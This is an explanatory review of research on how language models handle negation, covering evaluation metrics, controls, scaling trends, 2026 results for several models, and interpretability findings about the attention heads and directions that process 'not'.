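Testers often have no access to a commercial model's logits and must work with the text it returns. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, ask a model a question such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then, separately, "What is not the capital of Spain?" If the model answered the original question correctly, they check whether its second answer means something different. With $K$ as the set of questions it first answered correctly, $a_i$ as its original answer and $b_i$ as its answer to the negated question,

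$$\text{answer change rate} = \frac{\left|\{i \in K : b_i \text{ differs in meaning from } a_i\}\right|}{|K|}$$

A model that still answers "Madrid" when asked for a city that is not the capital of Spain is clearly wrong, but a changed answer isn't necessarily right. "Paris" and "banana" would both count as changes, so Yoon and colleagues added a category preservation rate, the share of changed answers that are still of the right kind, such as a city. This rate doesn't measure whether the new answer is true. That hardly matters for the capital of Spain, because every city other than Madrid is correct. But if a person has had two occupations, a model could name one for the original question and the other for the negated one, and the second answer would be wrong even though it changed. To avoid this in one of their six sources, a generator of fictional worlds, the team kept only questions with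 a single correct answer.

The rate also misses changes in probability that leave the model's top answer the same. In the worked example above, the odds against "dog" fell from 55:1 to 2.7:1, but the most probable answer was "frog" both times. And because $K$ contains only questions that a model got right, each model has its own set. Original accuracy ranged from 32.4% to 54.3% across the eight models that Yoon and colleagues tested. A more accurate model is tested on negated versions of harder questions, so a difference of a few points between two models may come from the questions rather than from how the models handle "not".

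### Consistency

Consistency asks for more than a changed answer. A model gets credit only if it answers every member of a set of related inputs correctly. If $G$ is the collection of sets, $\hat{a}_i$ is the model's answer and $a_i$ the correct one,

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\ \prod_{i \in g} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{a}_i = a_i\right]$$

The product is 1 when all the answers in a set are right and 0 when any of them is wrong.

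*CONDAQA* (Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović, 2022) used this measure on questions about Wikipedia passages that contain a negation. Paid workers rewrote each passage three times, once paraphrasing the negated statement, once changing what the negation applied to, and once removing the negation. They then answered the same question for all four versions. Removing the negation changed the answer to 77.7% of the questions, and changing what it applied to changed the answer to 70.6%.

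Accuracy on this test can be misleading. A program that always gives the most common answer, "No", is right 47.75% of the time, but its consistency is only 1.35% because few sets have "No" as the correct answer for all four passages. GPT-3, given a few worked examples, and a program trained on the questions without the passages had almost the same accuracy (52.42% and 52.32%), but GPT-3's consistency was 5.22% and the other program's was 11.80%. If GPT-3's errors had been random, it would have got all four answers right in about $0.5242^4$, or 7.5%, of the sets. A model does worse than that if it tends to repeat an answer across passages that need different ones. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) uses both measures on the same questions and treats consistency as arguably more important, since a model that is robust to negation should get both the original and the edited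 passages right.

A low consistency score doesn't show what went wrong, because the model may have misread the passage for reasons unrelated to negation. The score also depends on the size of the sets, so reporting only pairs can make a model look much better. The best model that Ravichander and colleagues tested, UnifiedQA-v2-3B, had a consistency of 42.18% on sets of four. On pairs of the original passage and one edit, it scored 72.80% for paraphrases, 55.68% for changes of scope and 57.22% for removed negations.

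It is more informative to score the edits that should change the answer separately from those that shouldn't. When UnifiedQA had answered correctly for the original passage, it was also right for 91.03% of the scope edits that left the answer the same, but for only 63.23% of those that changed it. A model that always repeated its original answer would score 100% and 0%, so UnifiedQA was responding to the edits, though not reliably.

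### Saying yes or no to everything

When a question has two possible answers, a model's bias towards one of them can look like a response to negation. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models share the human tendency to agree with whatever a survey asks. In English, the models leaned towards "no" whether asked "Do you agree sentence X is a definition?" or "Do you disagree sentence X is a definition?". Since "no" means disagreement in the first case and agreement in the second, the models favoured the word itself. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models leaned strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no".

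When the correct answers are known, that benchmark accounts for a bias toward one answer by calculating accuracy separately for the "yes" questions and the "no" questions and reporting the lower of the two. A model that is right on 95% of the "no" questions and 15% of the "yes" questions averages 55%, which looks like weak ability. The lower score, 15%, reveals its bias toward answering "no". A model that always gives the same answer scores 0.

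Many agree-or-disagree questions have no agreed answer, but a tester can still check whether a model's replies fit together. Suppose that $S$ and not-$S$ are contradictories. A model that must choose between agreeing and disagreeing, and that agrees with $S$ in 80% of its replies, should agree with not-$S$ in 20%. The complement test therefore adds the two rates, and the signed gap is how far their sum departs from 1:

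$$g = p(\text{agree with } S) + p(\text{agree with not-}S) - 1$$

| Behaviour | Agrees with $S$ | Agrees with not-$S$ | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent, leans towards $S$ | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Says yes to both | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Says no to both | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Ignores "not", agrees 20% of the time | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Ignores "not", agrees 50% of the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

A positive gap means that the model answers yes too often to both a proposal and its negation, and a negative gap means that it answers no too often to both. Elkins and Chun (2026) calculated this gap in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, an audit of 16 models' views on moral dilemmas. It was −0.54 for four small open-weight models, −0.08 for American commercial models and +0.16 for a group of Chinese models. The small models agreed with about 24% of proposals that someone should do something and about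 23% of proposals that the person should not. They may have ignored "not" or been inclined to disagree, since either would produce the same gap.

A gap of zero can hide a failure, as the last row of the table shows. A model that ignores "not" may agree with 90% of its replies on one topic and 10% on another. Its gaps are +0.8 and −0.8, which average to zero. So the tester should calculate the gap for each question before averaging, and look at its absolute size as well as its sign. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) takes the absolute value. It asks GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the probability of a future event $A$ and of its not happening, $A^c$, and scores each of 175 pairs by

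$$\left|\Pr(A) - (1 - \Pr(A^c))\right|$$

This score is the absolute value of the same gap, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel out, but it no longer shows whether the model assigned both outcomes too much probability or too little.

The two statements must be real contradictories. As Elkins and Chun point out, "He should rob the store" and "He should not rob the store" are contraries, because an action can be permissible without being required. Someone who thinks this of the robbery can disagree with both statements, so for contraries a negative gap may be coherent, but a positive one never is. Elkins and Chun argue that this made no practical difference to their results, because human coders found only one reply in 198 that called an action permissible but not required. That view may be uncommon for robbery and the other hard choices in their test, but it would be common for questions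 about etiquette or diet.

The tester can distinguish a model that always says "no" from one that disagrees with every statement by repeating the whole test with "Do you disagree?" in place of "Do you agree?" The first model's gap flips from −1 to +1, because its "no" now counts as agreement, while the second model's gap stays at −1.

### Controls

None of these measures shows by itself that the word "not" caused the result. Inserting any word lengthens and slightly changes a sentence, so a test needs a version with a neutral word of similar length. Kletz and colleagues used "very" for this. In Zhou and colleagues' example pair, the affirmative prompt has "indeed" where the negated one has "not". They don't describe "indeed" as a control, but it gives both prompts an extra word. It isn't quite neutral, because it stresses that the animal is an amphibian, which may strengthen the preference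 for "frog" and so exaggerate the effect of "not". "An animal that is also an amphibian" would be a fairer comparison.

Other designs deal with part of the problem. Yoon and colleagues changed "Who influenced" to "Who did influence" before adding "not", so that "did" appears in both questions. The paraphrases in Ravichander and colleagues' passages show how often rewording alone causes a model to make mistakes. Al Mofael and colleagues used a different kind of control, disabling randomly chosen parts of GPT-2 to see whether the parts they had singled out were special. This tests their intervention on the model, but not whether inserting another word would have had the same effect as "not".

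Repeated sampling shows how much a model's answers vary when the question stays the same. Elkins and Chun took 30 replies to each prompt at a temperature of 0.7, where temperature is the setting that controls how random a chat model's choice of words is. If a model agrees half the time, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/30}$, or about 0.09, for each rate and about 0.13 for the gap between two such rates. A gap of less than about 0.25 on a single question could therefore be noise. To test their overall results, they ran 2,000 simulations of each model in which the wording had no effect, and every model's answers varied more than in any of its simulations. They also ran seven of the models at temperature 0, where a model always chooses its most probable word, and the instability did not fall.

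Measurements of forecasts also need to allow for random variation. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* takes the median of several runs. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) counts a violation only when it exceeds a threshold based on the expected noise, since requiring the probabilities of a statement and its negation to sum to exactly 1 would be too strict. Yoon and colleagues had the open models give their most probable answer each time, which removes the randomness without measuring it.

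When a tester reads logits directly, running the model again gives the same numbers, so the uncertainty comes from the choice of questions. Zhou and colleagues' 648 entries contain only 162 different questions. If the four templates of a question always gave the same result, the margin of error on a negative accuracy near 50% would be about plus or minus 8 percentage points, and none of the six models could be distinguished from a coin toss. If the templates were fully independent, the margin would be about 4 points.

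A test of negation should also check whether the model answered the original prompt correctly. If a model gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, then "Sydney" is still a true answer to "What is not the capital of Australia?", and a test that ignores the first reply would credit the model with handling negation. Yoon and colleagues build this control into the answer change rate, and Hartmann and colleagues and Kletz and colleagues also used it. Zhou and colleagues instead kept every entry and reported positive accuracy alongside. Keeping every entry matters less when positive accuracy is above 90%. The control doesn't apply to moral dilemmas, which have no agreed correct answer.

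Finally, people should answer the same items, because some of a model's errors may be errors that people make too. Ravichander and colleagues had five workers answer every question in the development and test sets. They estimated human accuracy at 91.94% and consistency at 81.58%, against 73.26% and 42.18% for the best model. The human accuracy is somewhat inflated, because the team mostly kept questions on which at least four of the five workers agreed, and then scored each worker against the others. When four of the five answers match, that method automatically gives 80%. But the gap in consistency is too large for this to explain.

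The newer tests used people in other roles. Elkins and Chun had them classify a sample of the models' replies. Three members of Yoon and colleagues' team checked 240 of the negated questions and, separately, an automatic judge's grades for 240 of one model's answers. These checks don't show how people would answer the questions. One of Yoon and colleagues' examples is "What is never the capital of India?" A person might name another city, ask what the question means, or take "never" for a slip and say "New Delhi". If many people said "New Delhi", a model that gave the same answer would be making a mistake that people often make too.

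## Do recent models change their answer when a question is negated?

Recent models often give the same answer when a question is negated. In 2026 Yoon and colleagues added "not" or a similar expression to questions that eight models had answered correctly. Depending on the model, between 37% and 71% of the answers stayed the same. It is less clear how much this counts against the models, because hardly anyone would ask "What is not the capital of Spain?", and a listener might assume that the "not" was a mistake and say "Madrid".

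### Do larger models do better?

Early results suggested that larger models handled negation worse than smaller ones. In *Language models are not naysayers*, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) gave models statements such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of ___", each with a list of words that would make it false, such as "painkiller" and "drug". They took the model's most probable words and calculated what share of their combined probability belonged to words on the list. For GPT-Neo, a family of open-weight models, the share stayed below 15% at every size, but it was lowest for the smallest model, with 125 million parameters, and rose as the models grew.

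A model can score well on this measure because it lacks the relevant fact. A model that has never learned what ibuprofen is is unlikely to predict "painkiller", so it can avoid the false word without processing "isn't". A larger model is more likely to have learned the fact, and the stronger association makes the false word harder to avoid.

Truong and colleagues also ran inference tests, which depend less on knowing facts. Most models scored no better than chance, and size made almost no difference. Only models with the latest instruction tuning, which is further training to follow users' requests, scored above chance.

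Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, found that the effect of model size depended on the model family and the prompt. They built NeQA, a set of 1,718 negated questions with two options each. For example, "Child does not want?" has the options "love" and "marriage", and "marriage" counts as correct. When they asked only the questions, three of the four model families got worse with size. When they added a hint that a negated question calls for the wrong answer to the original question, GPT-3 models got worse and then better with size. When the prompt included worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, all four families improved with size.

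They explained all three patterns as a combination of two skills. Suppose a model answers a share $q$ of the original questions correctly and takes account of the negation in a share $u$ of cases. When it takes account of the negation, it switches to the other option, which is right if it knew the original answer. When it ignores the negation, it repeats its original answer, which is right only if that answer was wrong. If the two skills are independent,

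$$\text{accuracy} = uq + (1-u)(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(u - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

When $u$ is below one half, more knowledge lowers the score. A small model with $q = 0.6$ and $u = 0$ scores 40%. A medium model with $q = 0.8$ and $u = 0.1$ scores only 26%, although it is better at both skills. A large model with $q = 0.9$ and $u = 0.9$ scores 82%.

Zhang and colleagues measured question answering and negation understanding separately. As models grew, accuracy on the original questions rose steadily, while negation understanding stayed low and then jumped. The jump came at a smaller size with a better prompt or a stronger model family. If even the largest model in a family is too small to show the jump, scores on the negated questions only fall as size increases, and if the smallest model is already past it, they only rise.

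The account is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The trends rest on 100 questions. The team drew these from questions whose original versions larger models clearly answered better, so the steady rise in the first skill is partly a result of the selection. They measured the second skill by asking models whether "Child wants love" and "Child does not want love" are the same or different, which a model could answer by noticing the extra words. The worked examples also showed the models how to answer the original question and then choose the other option, so improvement with that prompt may show only that larger models are better at following a given procedure.

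More recent studies have mostly found that larger models handle negation better. *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies* (Kim, Koo and Lim, 2025) compared versions of Llama 3.1 on multiple-choice questions. It measured how often a model gave the correct answer and then repeated it when the question was negated. This share was 37 percentage points lower for the version with 405 billion parameters than for the one with 8 billion. *Negation: A Pink Elephant in the Large Language Models' Room?* (Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from three families and found that the larger ones more often gave opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation. All nine were instruction-tuned, which may explain why their results differ from those of Truong and colleagues.

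### How often do the models of 2026 repeat themselves?

Yoon and colleagues built a much larger collection of 105,048 question pairs from six existing sets. Two sets contain questions about facts, two about fictional people and places described in accompanying texts, and two about images, such as "What is not the color of the clean shirt?" The team used about half of the pairs for the results below. The last column is the category preservation rate.

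| Model | Answer change rate, average | Lowest and highest among the question sets | New answer of the right kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 39.1% | 14.1% to 66.4% | 94.3% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 47.4% | 31.1% to 58.3% | 96.8% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 62.6% | 42.9% to 77.5% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.9% | 24.5% to 66.2% | 96.6% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 28.9% | 13.5% to 43.3% | 87.2% |
| OLMo 3-7B | 46.0% | 30.5% to 65.3% | 93.4% |
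| GPT-5.6 Luna | 48.0% | 31.6% to 61.4% | 95.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.3% | 34.9% to 73.7% | 95.3% |

Larger Gemma models did better than smaller ones, but the two commercial models did no better than the largest Gemma. When the question was negated, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated about four in ten of its correct answers, and GPT-5.6 Luna repeated just over half. The averages for Llama and OLMo cover only four sets, because these models can't process images.

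These rates are too low for the models to have been guessing. A model that answered "What is not the capital of Spain?" with a random city would almost never say "Madrid", so the original answer must still have strongly influenced the models. The last column shows that they seldom gave the wrong type of answer to the negated questions.

GPT-5.6 Luna also screened the questions and graded all the models' answers, including its own. This probably had little effect on the repetition figures, since it is easy to judge whether two short answers mean the same thing. When the team checked the grades for Gemma 3-12B, they agreed with 98% of the grades that involved repetition. They did not report the same check for GPT-5.6 Luna's grades of its own answers.

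Yoon and colleagues found that models changed their answers less often when they had been more confident in them. This held on average over the six open-weight models, though the strength and shape of the relationship varied from model to model. Confidence was the average log-probability of the words in the original answer, which the researchers could obtain for those six models. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found that their models ignored negation more often when the answer was very well known, as measured by visits to the Wikipedia page of the answer's subject.

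Knowing a fact well can make a model worse at avoiding it when the question is negated. This would happen if "not" lowers the original answer's score by a limited amount, because an answer that starts well ahead of the others can still score highest. Yoon and colleagues offer a similar explanation based on the models' internal processing.

They also found that each model tends to favor a particular answer when a question of a given type contains a negation. For example, a model that usually says "Paris" when asked for a city that is not the capital of a given country will be right for Spain and wrong for France. Gemma 3-12B changed its answer in 53.2% of cases when its original answer differed from its favored one, and in 34.2% when the two were the same. Changes were also more common when the two answers differed in 42 of 44 combinations of model and question set.

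Part of this gap may come from how the team identified the favorites. They took the model's most frequent answer to the negated questions, including the repetitions. If a model repeats "blue" for many blue objects, those repetitions help make "blue" the favorite. Choosing the favorite from one half of the questions and measuring repetition on the other half would avoid this.

### Would a person say "Madrid"?

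The main objection to these results is that "Madrid" may be a sensible answer. A helpful listener could conclude that "not" was a typo for "now" or was left in by accident, and answer the question the speaker probably meant to ask.

Yoon and colleagues can't rule this out, because they didn't have people answer the questions. They told GPT-5.6 Luna to check that each question was grammatical and clear, and not to reject one for being unusual in conversation. They used the same criteria in their own checks. They also don't report what instructions the tested models received or whether the models could reason before answering. An instruction to take every question literally could have changed the results a lot.

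The effect of confidence doesn't settle the matter either. A model that treated the negation as a slip and corrected it would also repeat its most confident answers most often, because the better known a fact is, the more obvious it seems that someone asking about it wants that fact.

A better test uses negations that nobody would take for a mistake. Multiple-choice questions work well, because exams often ask which option is not correct. Kim and colleagues gave four models passages from the web, each with a question in four formats. One multiple-choice question was "Which team did not win the first Super Bowl?", and its four options included the Green Bay Packers, who won, and the Kansas City Chiefs, who lost. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the Packers for the original question and the Chiefs for the negated one. Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral-7B chose the Packers for both.

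Kim and colleagues report a "negation blindness" score, the share of all questions on which a model answered the original correctly and then gave the same answer to the negated version. Dividing this score by the model's accuracy on the original questions gives the share of its correct answers that it repeated. The table gives the answer change rate, which is 100% minus that share. For GPT-3.5's free answers, the repeated share is $42.98 / 89.33$, or 48.1%, so the answer change rate is 51.9%.

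| Format | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 59.3% | 54.5% | 65.1% | 44.9% |
| Multiple choice | 62.0% | 28.9% | 29.9% | 64.9% |
| Fill in the blank | 43.0% | 43.4% | 49.3% | 40.4% |
| Free answer | 51.9% | 61.0% | 67.5% | 69.2% |

If the models were mainly treating the "not" as a slip and correcting it, they should have done best on the multiple-choice questions. Only GPT-3.5 did, and Llama and Mistral did far worse on these than on any other format. Picking one of four options at random would avoid the original answer 75% of the time, and all four models avoided it less often than that. Correcting slips may explain some repeated answers to the odder questions, but the models also repeated answers where the "not" was clearly deliberate.

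The result depends a lot on the test. In the same table, Llama 3.1-8B changed 61.0% of its free answers, compared with only 28.9% of its answers in Yoon and colleagues' study. Kim and colleagues gave it a passage to read and took their questions from a quiz collection. They also sampled its answers with some randomness, whereas Yoon and colleagues used its most probable answer. Any of these differences may have affected the results, so neither figure measures how often Llama ignores "not" in general.

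Vrabcová and colleagues avoided odd questions by using statements. They gave a model a premise and a hypothesis and told it to act as a fact checker and reply "True" or "False". In a separate query, they gave it the same premise with the hypothesis negated, for example changing "There is someone jumping" to "There isn't anyone jumping". They had left out the neutral examples, so exactly one of the two hypotheses should be true. They used about 8,900 pairs in English, then translated them into Czech, German and Ukrainian.

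The larger models did much better here. The largest in each family, with 70 to 123 billion parameters, gave opposite answers to 70% to 95% of the pairs, depending on the dataset. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters did so for 76% to 89%. The models had to complete "The answer is:" with one of the two words, so they answered without writing out any reasoning. These results partly support the objection, because models that respond to "not" in ordinary statements may have another reason for ignoring it in strange questions.

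However, answering at random would produce opposite replies half the time, so these percentages look better than they would on an open question. Not all of the remaining failures are failures of negation. Some premises are short picture captions whose labels depend on common sense. If a caption only suggests that a hypothesis is true, a strict reader might reject both the hypothesis and its negation. This may be why the models did worse on the captions than on the longer factual premises from Wikipedia.

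We can also test the objection by showing the model that the negation is intended. Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 eight worked examples before each question. When all eight were negated, its negation blindness score was 10.5 points lower on yes/no questions and 8.5 points lower on multiple-choice questions than when none were, but 5.7 points higher on fill-in-the-blank questions. If Llama had been treating "not" as a typing error, the negated examples should have helped with every format.

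Warning models about negation has had mixed results. Truong and colleagues told models that a question required reasoning about negation, but scores on most inference tests stayed low. Barreto and Jana (2025), in *This is not a Disimprovement*, tried prompts that warned the model about negation and others that gave it a role to play. Accuracy rose by at most 3.17% overall, but by as much as 25.14% on items with what they call distractor negation. Reordering the parts of a prompt without changing its meaning also changed the results, so some of the gain from a warning may depend on where it appears.

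This evidence suggests that the oddness of the questions inflates the repetition rates but doesn't explain all of the repetition. None of these studies measures how large the effect is. A tester could measure it by giving people and models the same odd questions, then asking them for the same thing in a natural way, as in "Name a city that is not the capital of Spain".

### Does it help to reason first?

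Kim and colleagues asked their four models to reason step by step before answering. Averaged over the four formats, this lowered every model's negation blindness score by 5 to 12 points. But GPT-3.5 got 4.5 points worse on the yes/no questions.

GPT-3.5 can mention a negation in its written reasoning and still answer as if it weren't there. One item was a sentence with the name missing, about a Swedish actress who "didn't win" an Oscar for *Murder on the Orient Express*. GPT-3.5 first identified Ingrid Bergman as the Swedish actress who had won. It then wrote that, according to the question, this actress had not won, but still gave her name as the answer. It seems to have treated the question as a mistaken description of her, much as a person correcting a slip would.

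Training a model to reason at length had a larger effect. Kim and colleagues further trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 examples of worked reasoning. Its answer change rate on free answers, calculated as above, rose from 47% to 80%, while its accuracy on the original questions fell from 88.8% to 86.0%. When asked which player was not sent off in a football match, the retrained model first identified the player who had been sent off. It then wrote "But wait" and wrote that the question was about who was not sent off. The original Qwen2.5-7B named the player who had been sent off.

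Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that models without such training don't merely treat "not" as a typo. The argument has some force, since a model with more time to consider what the speaker meant should be better at spotting slips, yet this one took the "not" literally more often. But training on difficult problems may also teach a model to read every question as a puzzle in which each word matters. The training would then have changed both how well the model handles negation and how it interprets odd questions.

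OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, improved less. In Kim and colleagues' test, it answered that gjetost, a Norwegian cheese, "isn't the national cheese" of the United States, whereas GPT-3.5 had answered "Norway". But its answer change rate over all the free-answer questions was only about 62%, compared with 52% for GPT-3.5. Kim and colleagues left out o3, a later reasoning model, partly because of its cost. Their results for o1 and a retrained 7-billion-parameter model are a poor guide to the strongest reasoning models of 2026. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna are much newer, but we don't know whether they could reason before answering Yoon and colleagues' questions, so we can't tell how many of their repeated answers more reasoning would have prevented.

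## What happens inside a model when "not" is added?

When a model answers "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?", the reply doesn't show whether "not" affected the calculations behind it. Researchers can find out by recording and altering those calculations in open-weight models. Two teams did this for negation in 2026. Both found that "not" changes a model's internal calculations even when the model answers wrongly, but they disagree about how models arrive at an alternative answer.

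### Attention heads, MLP layers and patching

A language model represents each token of the prompt as a list of numbers, or vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B), and each layer adds to them. The model calculates the logits for the next word from the last token's final vector.

Each layer has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part. The attention part consists of many heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each head divides its attention among the tokens in shares that sum to 100%. If it gives 36% to "Spain", the information it copies comes largely from that word. The MLP part works on each token's vector separately. It contains thousands of units called neurons, and an active neuron adds its own fixed vector, which may make some words more likely and others less.

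Because every part adds to the vector, the final vector $h$ of the last token is a sum:

$$h = E + \sum_{i=1}^{L} (A_i + M_i)$$

Here $E$ is the token's starting vector, $L$ is the number of layers, and $A_i$ and $M_i$ are what attention and the MLP add in layer $i$. Researchers can use the logit lens to convert any single term into logits and see which words' scores it raises or lowers.

To test whether part of the model matters, researchers use activation patching. They run the model on two prompts, copy an internal value from one run into the other and see whether the output changes. Suppose they copy an attention head's output from "What is the capital of Spain?" into the run on the negated question, and "Madrid" becomes more likely. The head's original output in the negated run must then have helped make "Madrid" less likely. Researchers can also disable a part outright. As a control,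 they do the same to randomly chosen parts.

### From "not" to "not an amphibian"

Zhou and colleagues compared two ways a model could complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Under suppression, the model raises the logits of animal names and then lowers those of amphibians. Under construction, it first computes a representation of "not an amphibian", which raises the logits of suitable answers such as "dog". They traced how Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B process the negation to see which happens.

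Information about "not" soon reaches the word it negates. At the last token of phrases like "an amphibian", the team looked for a direction that separated the vectors for negated prompts from those for affirmative ones. In Llama, this direction separated the two kinds almost perfectly by layer 4, on prompts the team hadn't used to find it. This shows that attention has carried information about "not" to "amphibian", but not that the model has combined their meanings.

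Attention in the middle layers then carries information to the last token, where the model predicts the next word. The team disabled attention in a few neighbouring layers at a time by forcing the last token to attend only to itself and to the first token of the text, a start marker with no content. The last token already gives these two tokens 64% to 80% of its attention on average, depending on the model, which limits the disturbance. Disabling attention in the layers around layer 14 of Llama sharply reduced negative accuracy. Patching in attention outputs from the affirmative prompts also pointed to the middle layers.

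The main evidence for construction came from the logit lens. When the negated word was "gas", attention outputs in the middle layers raised "solid". For "located near the ocean" they raised "inland", and for "in Asia" they raised "America". To check this on the whole dataset, Zhou and colleagues took the ten words that attention raised most in each of layers 10 to 18 and had another language model pick out any that fitted the negated phrase. It found at least one for over 80% of the prompts. They also searched the words that attention lowered most for ones related to the negated concept itself, and found some for over 30% of the prompts. They concluded that models use both methods, but mainly construction.

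This count favors construction because it requires only one suitable word among 90. "Solid" and "gas" also appear together in many texts, so attention might raise "solid" even without "not". Running the same search on the affirmative prompts would check this, but Zhou and colleagues don't report doing so.

They then looked for the step from representation to answer in Llama's later MLPs, roughly layers 17 to 25. They used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a vector into a small number of features, each ideally with one recognisable meaning. For a prompt asking for operating systems that are not open source, one feature raised the scores of "Windows" and ".exe". This step is the least certain in their account, because they checked some 50 features for each of about 20 prompts and found features with a clear meaning that raised the scores of suitable answers for only eight prompts.

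### The pull of the shortcut answer

If models process "not", something else must explain why they often preferred "frog" after the negated prompt. Zhou and colleagues traced this preference to attention in the later layers. For each layer, they disabled attention at the last token from that layer to the end of the model, and they reported the best result.

| Model | Layers | Best layer to start from | Negative accuracy, full model | Late attention disabled |
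|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 32 | 17 | 50.5% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 28 | 23 | 57.6% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 36 | 28 | 55.7% | 64.2% |
| Gemma-2 | 42 | 27 | 49.7% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 32 | 18 | 45.2% | 65.9% |
| OLMo-2 | 32 | 21 | 54.0% | 68.7% |

The responsible parts are called shortcut attention heads because they promote words associated with "amphibian" with or without "not" before it. Disabling them left positive accuracy on the affirmative prompts close to its normal level.

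The improvement is probably somewhat overstated, because the team chose the best layer using the same prompts on which they measured it. The highest of 30 or so noisy scores will usually be too high. This selection effect could explain a good part of the roughly 8-point gain in the two Qwen models, but hardly the 17-point gain in Llama or the 21-point gain in Mistral. Weakening the models' preferences can't fully explain the larger gains either, because a model with no preferences would score 50%. With late attention disabled, the models still got about a third of the negated prompts wrong, so shortcut heads can't be the only cause of the errors.

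A similar conflict appears when a prompt forbids a word. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) gave models instructions such as "do not mention X". Early layers suppressed the forbidden word, while a few attention heads in the middle layers made it more likely.

### A shared direction for negation

Yoon and colleagues studied questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" in four assistant models, mainly Gemma 3-12B. For most of the analysis, they used only pairs where the model had switched to another answer of the right kind.

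They measured each intervention by how far it moved the model's preference back towards the original answer. 0% means no effect, and 100% means that the preference between, for example, "Madrid" and "Paris" is the same as it was without "not". Blocking the direct route from "not" to the last token moved the preference by only 1.3%. Blocking the route from "not" to words like "the capital of" in layers 8 to 11 moved it by 15.1%, and blocking the route from those words to the last token in layers 22 to 25 moved it by 21.9%. So here too, "not" first affects the words near it, and the middle layers carry the result to the end of the prompt.

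At the last token, "not" had much the same effect whatever the question was about. The team calculated the average difference between the vectors for the negated and original prompts:

$$d = \text{average of } \left[h(x^{\text{neg}}) - h(x)\right]$$

Here $h(x)$ is the vector at the last token of prompt $x$ in a given layer. In layer 22, the individual differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.853 with $d$, where 1 would mean they all pointed the same way. Subtracting $d$ from the vector for the negated question returned Gemma 3-12B to its original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. The direction therefore works more like a general signal that later layers turn into a different answer, and doesn't contain that answer itself.

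The other models responded less. The table shows how often they gave the original answer when the team subtracted $d$ once, at a layer chosen beforehand.

| Model | Layer | Nothing removed | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 18 | 13.8% | 40.1% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 24 | 4.6% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 24 | 19.6% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24 | 1.1% | 11.6% |

(The "nothing removed" column should be zero, since the team had selected pairs in which the model changed its answer. Presumably some answers came out differently when they ran the models again.)

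Layer 24 was a poor choice for Llama because the intervention had its largest effect in layer 13. In a later experiment on factual questions, removing the direction in layer 14 moved Llama's preference 21.0% of the way back, but the model gave the original answer in only 21.3% of cases. Qwen's preference moved by only 5.0%. The evidence for Yoon and colleagues' claim of a shared signal is therefore good for Gemma but rather weak for the other models.

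Translation experiments provide independent evidence for a strong negation direction in Llama. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) took 150 pairs of sentences, such as "We will not finish the chapter tonight" and the same sentence without "not", and averaged the difference between a model's vectors for each pair. They then added this average to the model's vectors, or subtracted it, while the model translated other sentences. In the same assistant version of Llama 3.1-8B, this added a negation to 94.9% of translations from English and removed one from 91.0%. Random directions typically had no effect. The English direction also worked on Vietnamese, French and Chinese sentences, though less reliably in some of the six models they tested.

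Nguyen and colleagues intervened more strongly, multiplying the direction by 2, 4 or 6 and applying it to every word of the sentence, whereas the table above shows a single subtraction at one token. Their task, translation, was also simpler because it only requires keeping the "not", while naming a city that is not the capital of Spain requires finding another city.

### How the original answer loses support

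Yoon and colleagues next looked for the parts of Gemma 3-12B that turn the signal into a new answer. Some attention heads normally retrieve the answer by attending to the word that identifies it, such as "Spain". When "not" appears, these heads attend to that word less, while other heads attend more to words like "the capital of" and raise the logits of cities in general. Certain neurons then make particular cities more likely.

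The clearest example is head 13 in layer 31. When Gemma changed its answer, this head's attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36.3% on the original question to 8.6% on the negated one. When Gemma repeated its answer, the head's attention fell only from 38.1% to 17.2%. Differences between the questions don't explain this gap, because it also appeared within a set of 150 questions where Gemma changed its answer with some wordings of the negation and repeated it with others. For those questions, the head's attention after negation averaged 8.5% when Gemma changed its answer and 16.2% when it didn't.

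This head has only a small effect on its own. Restoring what it normally copies from words like "Spain" raised the probability of the original answer by about 14%. Restoring the full output of five selected heads multiplied that probability by about 31, and restoring 256 selected neurons multiplied it by nearly 58. Restoring the heads and neurons together moved the preference 35.2% of the way back, compared with 2.2% for randomly chosen ones. These parts clearly matter, but they don't explain most of the effect of "not".

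The neurons also suppress answers, and this was their main effect when the team doubled the changes that "not" caused in them. The alternative answer fell to about a third of its earlier probability, while the original answer fell to less than a thousandth of its own, so the alternative still gained relative to the original.

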